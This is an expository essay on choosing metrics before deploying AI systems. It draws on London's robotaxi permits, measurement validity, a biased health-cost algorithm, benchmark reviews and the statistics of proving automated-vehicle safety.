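# Choosing Metrics for AI Systems Before Deployment: Safety, Efficiency and Side Effects

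## What does it mean to judge an AI system by metrics chosen in advance?

Before anyone releases an AI system, someone has to decide that it is good enough. The system may be a self-driving car, a language model (a program that responds to text with text) or a software agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Developers usually make this decision, though a regulator or local authority has a say over some products. They all rely on metrics. A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number people use to judge it, such as injury crashes per million miles. Testing before release, called pre-deployment evaluation, provides some of these numbers. Choosing metrics in advance means deciding what to count, how to count it and what result would be good enough before anyone knows the results.

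London will have to make a decision of this kind, because several companies want to run driverless taxis there. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, they can get a permit from a national body, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, but only if the local taxi licensing authority consents. In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL), which also runs the buses and the Underground. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance to local authorities, explains the procedure. TfL has six weeks to consent or refuse. If it doesn't respond, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. The Act lists no criteria that TfL must use to decide.

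No company had applied by mid-October 2026, according to *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026), and TfL was still drafting its guidance for applicants. The British company Wayve and Uber had already opened one robotaxi service, but it kept a licensed driver in every car because it operated under the ordinary private hire rules, which require one, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). So TfL had some time to work out what it would want to know. Once an application arrives, six weeks will hardly be long enough to measure anything that nobody was already measuring.

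The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) suggests how many metrics a self-driving car service might need. The committee, made up of elected members who scrutinise the city's transport, asked about crashes, delays to buses, pollution outside schools, access for disabled passengers, dealings with the emergency services and the livelihoods of private hire drivers. No single number covers all of these. Safety could be measured by injury crashes per million miles, efficiency (what the service delivers for what it uses up) perhaps by the share of miles a car drives with a passenger, and the effect on the streets by minutes of delay to buses. A good score on one of these can go with a bad score on another, and sometimes causes it. A car that halts whenever it is unsure may injure few people but block a junction. An operator that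 keeps empty cars circling near busy corners will cut waiting times but add traffic.

British law splits the work roughly between national and local bodies. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from the transport department to the committee, explains that safety standards are the same across the country while local authorities consider local impacts. TfL therefore need not assess whether a car can drive itself safely, because the Vehicle Certification Agency does that. But the committee pointed out that operators base their safety claims on US cities, and it doubted that the claims would carry over to London's complicated roads. That worry seems fair, since crash rates depend on the streets as well as the cars.

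### The terms, applied to a taxi fleet

Researchers call safety a construct, meaning a quality that people want to know about but cannot observe directly. They have to pick something observable to stand in for it, which is called a proxy. Accessibility is also a construct, and a city might use the share of the fleet's cars with a wheelchair ramp as its proxy. This would address the committee's complaint that the cars on trial in London cannot take a wheelchair, but not its complaint that, with no driver aboard, nobody is there to help an older or disabled passenger from the kerb to the seat. A fleet with a ramp in every car would score 100 per cent without solving that second problem.

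A number also needs a baseline to be compared with. For crashes, the obvious baseline is human private hire drivers on the same streets at the same hours. For traffic, the choice is harder because it depends on how passengers would have travelled otherwise. A driverless taxi that replaces a minicab trip leaves the number of cars on the road unchanged, while one that replaces a bus trip adds a car.

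A pass mark is the value of a metric that a system must reach before release. It need not equal the baseline. The London Assembly Transport Committee (2026) noted that the public wants more reassurance about safety from driverless cars, which is a reason to require them to beat human drivers by some margin. Its call for evidence also cited London's existing targets: "Vision Zero" (the aim of ending deaths and serious injuries on the city's roads), a 10 to 15 per cent cut in traffic, and a goal that people make 80 per cent of trips by public transport or by active modes such as walking and cycling. These targets apply to the whole city, so they don't set how many extra miles a fleet of two hundred taxis may drive. A usable pass mark would be narrower, and might require that the cars run empty for no more than a third of their miles.

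Metrics also differ in when they become available. A lagging metric counts the outcome itself, such as injuries in the fleet's first year, so it is available only after use has begun. Testers measure a leading metric, such as near misses during trials, earlier to predict the outcome. Koopman's *Leading and Lagging Metrics (Metrics Episode 6)* (2020), a short piece on self-driving cars, explains that a decision to deploy has to rest on leading metrics because the crash counts do not exist yet. Engineers can forecast serious crashes from a count of minor ones if they know the ratio between the two, as they do for human drivers, but they cannot assume that self-driving cars will have the same ratio.

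Side effects are easy to confuse with external costs. A side effect is a change that a system makes to its surroundings and that its task did not call for. An external cost is a cost that falls on people other than the system's maker and its users. A taxi that stops in front of a fire engine produces both, and *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reports that driverless taxis have made headlines for impeding first responders. A system can also produce one without the other. A taxi that stalls across the gate of its own depot has a side effect, but the operator bears the cost. A private hire driver who loses work to the fleet bears an external cost even when the taxis only carry passengers as intended, so an engineer who searched the cars' behaviour for faults would not find that cost.

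### Why choose before the results are in

There are three main reasons for settling these matters before the cars start work.

Some harm cannot be undone. If a city judges safety only by deaths in service, somebody has to die before the metric shows a problem. But if the taxis hold up traffic and slow the buses, the national agency can vary or withdraw the permit, and the buses will probably recover. The case for measuring before deployment is therefore strongest for deaths and serious injuries, where British law already requires an assessment before a car may drive itself, and weaker for congestion, which a city could reasonably monitor once the taxis are in service.

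Job losses are only partly reversible, because a driver who has sold the car and left the trade may not return when a robotaxi permit lapses. In the autumn of 2026, Minneapolis debated a rule requiring a human monitor in every driverless taxi. Supporters said that thousands of drivers could otherwise lose their work, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). They also wanted time to study the matter, and the rule would not have applied until October 2027. The mayor vetoed it, and the council failed to override the veto on a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. In neighbouring St. Paul, the council president proposed a study before any rules, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare*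 (2026).

People who pick a metric after seeing the results can pick one that makes a system look better than it is. Suppose a driverless fleet and a fleet of human drivers have the following records, which are made up but realistic.

| | Driverless fleet | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10 | 12 |
| Total miles | 5 million | 5 million |
| Miles with a passenger aboard | 3 million | 4 million |
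| Crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Crashes per million passenger-carrying miles | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The operator can truthfully announce that its cars crash less per mile, while a rival truthfully announces that they crash more per mile of actual service. Both denominators are defensible, and someone who already knows the results can easily believe the argument for the one that suits them. Choosing a measure after seeing the results also makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. Suppose the fleet changes nothing, and an analyst checks twenty independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by accident. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the analyst has to name one measure beforehand, the chance is only 5 per cent. The same problem arises when opponents of the fleet look for twenty kinds of damage. However, an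 operator that knows the measure in advance can aim at it, and measures tend to become less reliable once people do (an observation known as Goodhart's law).

Some metrics must be chosen in advance because the data cannot be collected later. To tell whether the taxis slowed the buses, TfL needs journey times on the same routes from before the taxis arrived. Near misses can't be counted later unless someone logs them at the time. For empty miles, the operator holds the record of when a car had a passenger in it. Wright reports that the committee recommended compulsory monitoring of empty miles and comprehensive data-sharing. It had reason to ask early, because TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the committee that TfL cannot put conditions on a permit it does not issue, and has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". The transport department intends to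 collect reports from the first services, possibly on congestion and accessibility as well as safety, but in March 2026 it was still developing the framework for them. A city that wants a particular number should therefore get the operator's agreement to provide it before approving the service.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All of this assumes that people can tell in advance what to measure. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic reason to doubt this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*,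 a law review article, attributes the problem to the way technologies normally develop. A young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only after people have turned it into products, used them widely and arranged other parts of life around them.

Fifty driverless taxis in a city the size of London would not affect traffic enough for anyone to distinguish the effect from normal weekly variation. Ten thousand might, but by then the operators would have built depots, some residents would have given up their cars, many private hire drivers would have found other work, and a mayor who wanted to remove the fleet would have to take it away from voters who used it every day.

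The dilemma is probably less severe for London than it was for San Francisco, because a late adopter can study cities that went first. The committee took evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who was San Francisco's director of transportation when driverless taxis arrived there, and who questioned the operators' safety claims. But neither Tumlin nor the operators could supply evidence about a driverless service in London.

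Collingridge proposed ways to deal with the difficulty of controlling a technology early. As Genus and Stirling list them, they include keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, managing its entrenchment, and watching for signs that a decision was mistaken while people can still correct it. The British permit scheme would help with the last of these, because a permit holder that wants to add vehicles needs the local authority's consent again. So, despite Calderato's remark, TfL may get a later say if the first permit covers few enough cars that the operator has to come back for more. TfL cannot write that limit into the permit, but it can tell an applicant beforehand that it will refuse a larger request.

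If that is right, metrics from before release have to be forecasts, and metrics from after release have to check them. Even the choice of a test involves forecasting. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, write the value of an evaluation *a* as

u(a) = E[information gain] − E[ethical harm] − E[cost],

where E marks an expected value, since a team can only estimate all three before it runs the test. The harm in the formula includes harm that the testing itself does. A taxi with a licensed driver ready to take over exposes the public to less danger than one without, and for the same reason it yields less information about a service that will have no such driver.

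A forecast is useful to a city only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator logs forty near misses per million miles in testing and assumes, from experience with human drivers, one injury crash for every two hundred near misses. That predicts 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, or four in the fleet's first twenty million. Koopman asks for this kind of argument for why an early number should predict a later one, and warns against choosing a metric because it is easy to measure. If the fleet then has four or five injury crashes, TfL has some reason to trust the near-miss count and can give it weight when the operator asks for more cars. If it has twelve, chance is an unlikely explanation. Most likely, the ratio for human drivers did not apply to the fleet, and TfL needs to set a new pass mark before it considers a larger one.

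## How do you get from a goal to something that can be measured?

A near-miss count can mislead a city about injuries because it is only a proxy. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years choosing proxies for constructs such as ideology and democracy, and have developed a method for this called measurement theory. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) argues that people who test AI systems should use this method too.

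A team first names the construct it wants to measure, then defines it precisely, including what observable evidence would count. Next, it builds an instrument, such as a set of scoring rules, to turn that evidence into numbers. Finally, it tests whether the numbers measure what the definition describes.

A developer may want to know how often a chatbot demeans social groups, but that could cover any group and almost any insult. Wallach and colleagues narrow it to particular groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and particular patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The score for one reply is the number of times these patterns occur in it. After defining the score, the developer decides who will count the patterns. Linguists know the patterns best, members of the groups know how it feels to be demeaned, and crowdworkers (people hired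 online for small tasks) cost less but need more training.

More people can argue about the definition if it is written before the instrument is built. A disabled reader of a plain-English definition might object that its list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", but she would be unlikely to find that omission in a scoring program.

AI researchers often skip defining the concept they want to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) for stereotyping by language models. According to Wallach and colleagues, both go almost directly from a broad description of a stereotype to test items. Crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. If they disagreed, the scores are hard to interpret.

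### Testing the proxy

A measurement can go wrong at random or in a consistent direction. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate this with a person's height. If h is the true height, the nth measurement is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error. When the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many measurements approaches h. When they lean one way, more measurements don't help. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, and men do so more often and by more, so a million profiles would still give the wrong averages.

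*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models to grade other models' answers, explains that random error makes a measurement less reliable, while consistent error makes it less valid. A grader that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly reliable, but it would be measuring length rather than quality. A simple way to check reliability is to measure the same thing twice. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model rated from his students' test results. He scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching probably hadn't changed that much.

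Validity is harder to check because the true value is unknown. Both papers divide validity into seven kinds, each providing a different sort of evidence.

*Face validity* means the results look plausible. If a chatbot's reply is full of slurs but its demeaning-language score is zero, a colleague will probably notice that the list of demeaning terms omits slurs. This check is quick but subjective.

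*Content validity* means that a measure covers all of the concept it is meant to measure and nothing else. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

*Convergent validity* means that the scores agree with other trusted measures of the same construct. The chatbot's developer could compare the human readers' counts with those of a program trained to find the same patterns. But agreement with a flawed measure is not good evidence of validity. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of any other program that relied on arrests, because both would share a fault.

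A test has *discriminant validity* if its scores don't vary with factors that should be irrelevant to what it measures. Some tests of mathematical reasoning lack it. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that language models' scores on these tests rise and fall with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data.

A metric has *predictive validity* if its scores predict a separate outcome that the construct should affect. For self-driving cars, near-miss counts have predictive validity if fleets with more near misses later have more injury crashes, provided every fleet records crashes the same way.

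*Hypothesis validity* is similar, and some researchers merge the two. It means that the scores agree with what people already have good reason to believe. If demeaning replies are a common source of complaints, replies with high scores should attract more complaints.

*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using a measure's scores, which can be harmful even when the measure is accurate. For example, a developer who blocks every reply with a high demeaning-language score may also block useful answers to disabled people who ask for advice about their own lives.

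None of these checks is conclusive, and a measure that passes them in one setting may fail in another. The London Assembly committee feared this about American safety figures.

### Health spending as a proxy for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Optum sold it, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. The software used spending as a proxy for the construct, the need for care. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims.

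The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The software was fair when judged by its own target, which was cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

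This happened because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor even when insured, that some Black patients distrust the health system, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently. A patient's costs could therefore be low because of good health or missed care, and the software could not distinguish the two.

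To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new models on the hospital's data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Doctors had the final say on most admissions to the programme but corrected only a small part of the bias.

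Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people cost more on average, insurers record spending carefully, and the programme existted partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also judged the ten most widely used products of this type by how accurately they predicted costs. Cost therefore looked good on convergent validity, but it failed on discriminant validity because it also measured access to care. Detecting this required checking the scores against health as well as spending.

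Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" and said the cost model was only one of many things doctors were supposed to consider, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Changing the software's target reduced the bias by 84 per cent, according to the same report. PBS reported that Optum was working with the researchers to fix the problem, but it is unclear whether hospitals received a corrected version.

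In 2024 the US health department issued a rule against biased decisions made with clinical software, according to the American College of Radiology's *HHS Updates Regulations on Nondiscrimination and Algorithm Use* (2024). The rule's text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids health providers to discriminate through such tools and requires them to look for tools that use race, sex, age and similar traits as inputs. Optum's software used age and sex but deliberately left out race. A hospital that followed the rule would have found the software, but might then have checked it for age or sex bias instead of racial bias.

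*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra data can make predictions worse when the target is a proxy, though developers often assume it can only help. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives where there are far more police, that person probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record, and so may well be less likely to commit another. But the extra police also make another arrest more likely. Adding the neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrests and worsens its predictions of crime.

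Checking a target for bias can require relatively little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the health-cost case. AEquity identified the less biased target from 1,024 patient records, about 3 per cent of those available. A developer could run a check of that size before release.

### How often do researchers check?

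Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They searched for such benchmarks in the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A language model screened the 2,189 matches. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522 that remained, kept 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

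Almost every benchmark had at least one weakness. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used a complete real-world task. About 12 per cent took all their test items from data that was easy to get, and another 27 per cent took some of them from it, which can distort results. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not show how well the model handles larger numbers. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks came with error estimates or statistical tests, without which a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is luck. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

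The review makes eight recommendations:

1. Define the quality being measured, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose test items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have already seen the questions in training, and keep some questions secret.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
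7. Study the errors that models make.
8. Explain why the benchmark is valid.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Solving one takes reading comprehension and logic as well as arithmetic, so they would measure how much each skill contributes. They would also let a model answer with an expression for the scoring program to evaluate, so that arithmetic slips don't count as reasoning failures. Models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same type, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data. The reviewers conclude that GSM8K is a reasonable test of school mathematics but that its link to logical reasoning in general is less clear.

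The percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which matter a great deal in decisions about whether to release a model. But disagreement among reviewers seems unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16 per cent. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper about testing software agents, still finds that construct validity gets limited attention.

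*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a different paper with almost the same title, collects 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers. It links each measure to the part of the system it examines and the harm it might signal. For a lending program, the measure might be the share of applicants approved in each group. The criterion would be that the shares are equal, the hazard would be a gap between them, and the harm would be people wrongly refused loans.

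About 90 per cent of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, with fairness accounting for 46 per cent. Very few concerned dignity or sustainability. Most measures applied to the model or its output, and only a quarter to how people interact with that output. Rismani and colleagues also found little guidance on what value of a measure should cause concern, so a hospital or city that used one would usually have to decide for itself what value is acceptable.

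### Choosing a metric for a screening test

Even when people agree on what to observe, the formula that turns observations into a score can favour the wrong system. Suppose a hospital tests two models that look for a disease in scans of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill. Model A flags nobody. Model B flags 45 of the 50 ill patients, but also 95 healthy ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
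| Ill patients found | 0 | 45 |
| Ill patients missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Cost, at 100 per missed case and 5 per false alarm | 5,000 | 975 |

Model A is more accurate even though it is useless, because accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad and most patients are healthy. If a missed case counts as 100 units of harm and a false alarm as 5, Model B's mistakes do about a fifth as much harm as Model A's. These weights don't have to be exact. Model B catches 45 more cases but raises 95 more false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever a missed case is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm (95 ÷ 45).

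The general formula for the expected cost per patient is

p × C(miss) × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × C(false alarm) × (1 − specificity),

where p is the share of patients who are ill, sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model finds, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it correctly leaves alone. Model B scores 0.9 on both, which gives 0.05 × 100 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.975, or 975 for 1,000 patients. The hospital can set p to the share it expects among its own patients, whatever the share in the test data. Accuracy has no such adjustment. If half the patients in the test data were ill, Model A's accuracy would drop from 95 to 50 per cent although the model had not changed.

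*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Methods* in 2024) offers a procedure for avoiding such mistakes in medical imaging. The user starts with the medical problem and fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties that affect the choice of metric, such as how rare the disease is, whether some errors are worse than others, and whether the exact outline of a tumour matters or only its position. A flowchart then uses these properties to select suitable metrics, and further guidance covers how to apply them to the data. For the hospital above, where some errors are much worse than others, the procedure would lead to expected cost.

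The choice of metrics does not depend on the algorithm's design. Planning radiotherapy requires exact outlines, while tracking cells under a microscope may require only their centres, so the two tasks need different metrics even if the same type of neural network does both. The procedure usually recommends several metrics, which the user must then weigh against each other.

Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) report in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* that the organizers of more than half of the biomedical imaging competitions held between 2018 and 2022 gave no reason for their choice of metric, and those of another quarter cited its popularity. They warn that a leading program for finding brain tumours could score highly on a popular metric while consistently missing small tumours that matter to the patient.

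The evidence for *Metrics Reloaded* is mostly expert agreement. A consortium of 73 specialists developed it through five workshops and nine surveys, and more than 75 per cent had to approve each part. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show quantitatively that one set of metrics is better than another.

The procedure also does not specify how to choose the weights of 100 and 5. Few people can say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, but most can choose between two concrete results. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) uses such choices to infer the metric a person implicitly holds.

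Someone who prefers Model B to Model A must think that a missed case is worse than 2.1 false alarms. A third option, Model C, finds 48 of the 50 patients but raises 245 false alarms. It finds three more patients than Model B but raises 150 more false alarms, or 50 for each extra patient. If the person still prefers Model B, they must think a missed case is as bad as somewhere between 2.1 and 50 false alarms. The computer picks the next pair of models to split that range, and a few more answers narrow it a good deal.

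There is little evidence that this works with real people. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) describes a preliminary trial that compared ten people's later choices with those implied by their inferred metrics. The method also assumes that people can give sensible answers about tables of correct and incorrect results. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) set out to examine that assumption. Somebody also has to decide whom to ask, because patients, doctors and insurers may well give different ratios, and the calculation can't determine whose should count.

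Elicitation of this sort helps only once people know which errors they are trading off. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes starting earlier, with the worries of people who will use a system or be affected by its results. The team gathers these worries through interviews, workshops and surveys. It then turns each one into a named construct with possible indicators, and notes which indicators it can check from the system's outputs and which it can observe only in use.

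In one illustrative example, a rail operator wants software to rank job applicants. Managers ask whether it will save staff time or create rework, which becomes the construct "productivity". Staff might ask whether they will be blamed for the software's mistakes, which becomes "accountability". One possible indicator of productivity is the number of minutes staff spend rechecking each shortlist. The example was not a field trial, so we don't yet know whether organisations that use this approach make better decisions. But it would have given someone the chance to ask, before hospitals bought Optum's software, whether the sickest patients were really the ones with the highest bills.

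### Qualities that resist a number

Some critics doubt that careful definition can make every construct measurable, and their usual example is fairness. Jacobs and Wallach cite a philosopher's account of four ideas of equal opportunity, and estimate that the usual statistical comparisons between groups could capture one or two of them at most. Such comparisons cover only what a system does, so they leave out whether the institution around it is just.

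The dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows how hard it is to turn a goal like fairness into a measurement. An investigation found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct, and mathematicians have since shown that a program like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, which a better formula would not have settled. Because the two sides argued in formulas, most of the people affected by the scores could not take part.

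One reply is that measurement need not produce a number. Wallach and colleagues include qualitative methods in measurement, and Rismani and colleagues describe a family of largely qualitative assessments of a system's effects on particular people in a particular place. Transport for London (TfL), for example, could record the share of taxis with a ramp and also ask disabled passengers to make real trips and describe what happened between the kerb and the seat. TfL could then use the ramp figure to compare operators and the passengers' accounts to learn what the figure missed.

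This seems right, but a written account has no obvious pass mark, and a busy official may find it easier to act on the figure. TfL could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand what the accounts must show, for example that every wheelchair user in the trial got from the kerb to a secured seat without help from a stranger.

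## How can an automated vehicle be shown to be safe before it has driven enough?

Road deaths are easy to define, and the police record nearly all of them. But they are rare for the distance driven. About 32,700 people died on American roads in 2013, while Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet that drives one million miles will probably have no deaths even if its cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers.

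In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive before its record on deaths was good evidence of its safety.

### How many miles would be enough?

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through a mile without one is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. A developer whose fleet has driven n miles without a death would like to claim that its death rate is below F. That is reasonable if a fleet with a rate of F would have been unlikely to get so far. At a confidence level of C, "unlikely" means a probability of 1 − C, so

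(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and the formula becomes

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) ÷ F.

Automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. This distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

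The number of miles required without a death depends on the confidence level. It falls to about 64 million at 50 per cent, a level carmakers sometimes accept for components, and rises to about 422 million at 99 per cent. It also depends on the human death rate, which varies by year and country. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives more recent figures of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. At 95 per cent confidence, an operator would therefore need about 222 million miles without a death to match American drivers and about 575 million to match British ones.

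All these figures assume a perfect record. With one death, a fleet would need 435 million miles in total to support the same claim against the 1.09 rate, and with two deaths it would need 578 million.

A fleet that is only a little safer than human drivers will have some deaths, and for that reason its developer needs far more miles to show the improvement. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20 per cent lower than the human one. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would have 3.0 deaths on average and the fleet 2.4. Counts this small vary by one or two through luck alone, so nobody could tell the two records apart. More driving helps, but slowly. The expected gap grows in proportion to the miles, while the random variation also grows, in proportion to their square root. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles required is

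n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) ÷ (H − λ))²,

where H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate. Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives 95 per cent confidence, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The result is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. Over that distance human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99, a gap that luck would rarely produce. An improvement of 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles.

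| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a single event, to show a rate no higher than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Large improvements are easier to detect. If a fleet's death rate were a fifth of that of human drivers, about 580 million miles of driving would give an 87 per cent chance of showing that it was lower. That distance is still far beyond any test programme, but a serious trial could produce useful evidence on injuries and crashes.

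The calculation also assumes that the same software drove every mile. But developers keep changing the software, and an update could suddenly make a fleet more dangerous. Strictly, the count should restart with each version, but then no version would collect enough miles.

### Substitutes for miles

A regulator who wants an answer sooner has to rely on leading metrics, which count something more common than a death. The simplest is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. Testers log each occasion when the time drops below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. But this misses some obvious dangers. A car travelling one metre behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing. A child hidden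 behind a parked van does not enter the calculation until the car's sensors detect her.

Rule violations, such as running a red light, are easier to define, and testers can count them even when nobody comes close to being hurt. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus has a safety problem whether or not it hits a child. But violations are an imperfect measure of danger. A simple count would include crossing a solid line to give a cyclist room, but omit passing a crowded playground at exactly the speed limit.

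Testers usually define a near miss as a low time to collision together with hard braking or a swerve. In an automated car, the log often comes from the same sensors the car uses to drive. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it doesn't brake, and it may not log a near miss either. The count could therefore miss the faults most likely to kill someone. Developers can reduce this risk by checking recordings with separate software or with cameras outside the car.

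Each of these metrics is only as good as the evidence that it predicts crashes. Researchers could test this fairly quickly for minor crashes by comparing several fleets or several versions of one fleet's software. For deaths they would again lack data, since each fleet would need enough deaths for its rate to be measurable. Koopman and Widen expect that nobody will know how accurate predictions about deaths are until fleets have driven hundreds of millions of miles. A metric that predicts minor crashes well may still fail to predict deaths. For example, a software update might make cars better at avoiding scrapes in car parks but no better at seeing pedestrians at night.

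Simulation offers a way around the shortage, because a computer can repeat a rare situation as often as the tester likes. A car's crash rate is the sum, over every situation it might meet, of how often the situation arises per mile (f) multiplied by the chance that the car then crashes (p):

crash rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once every 100,000 miles, and the automated vehicle hits the child in one of every 1,000 simulations of this situation. The situation would then add one crash per 100 million miles. That rate is too low to measure in a road trial, but a computer can simulate the situation 100,000 times and find about a hundred crashes.

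Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, and obtaining them endangered no one. But software can avoid many human crashes simply because it doesn't get drunk or speed, and records of human crashes leave out situations in which only software would fail. Koopman and Widen worry in particular about events such as a large power cut, which could disable traffic lights and confuse hundreds of identical cars at once.

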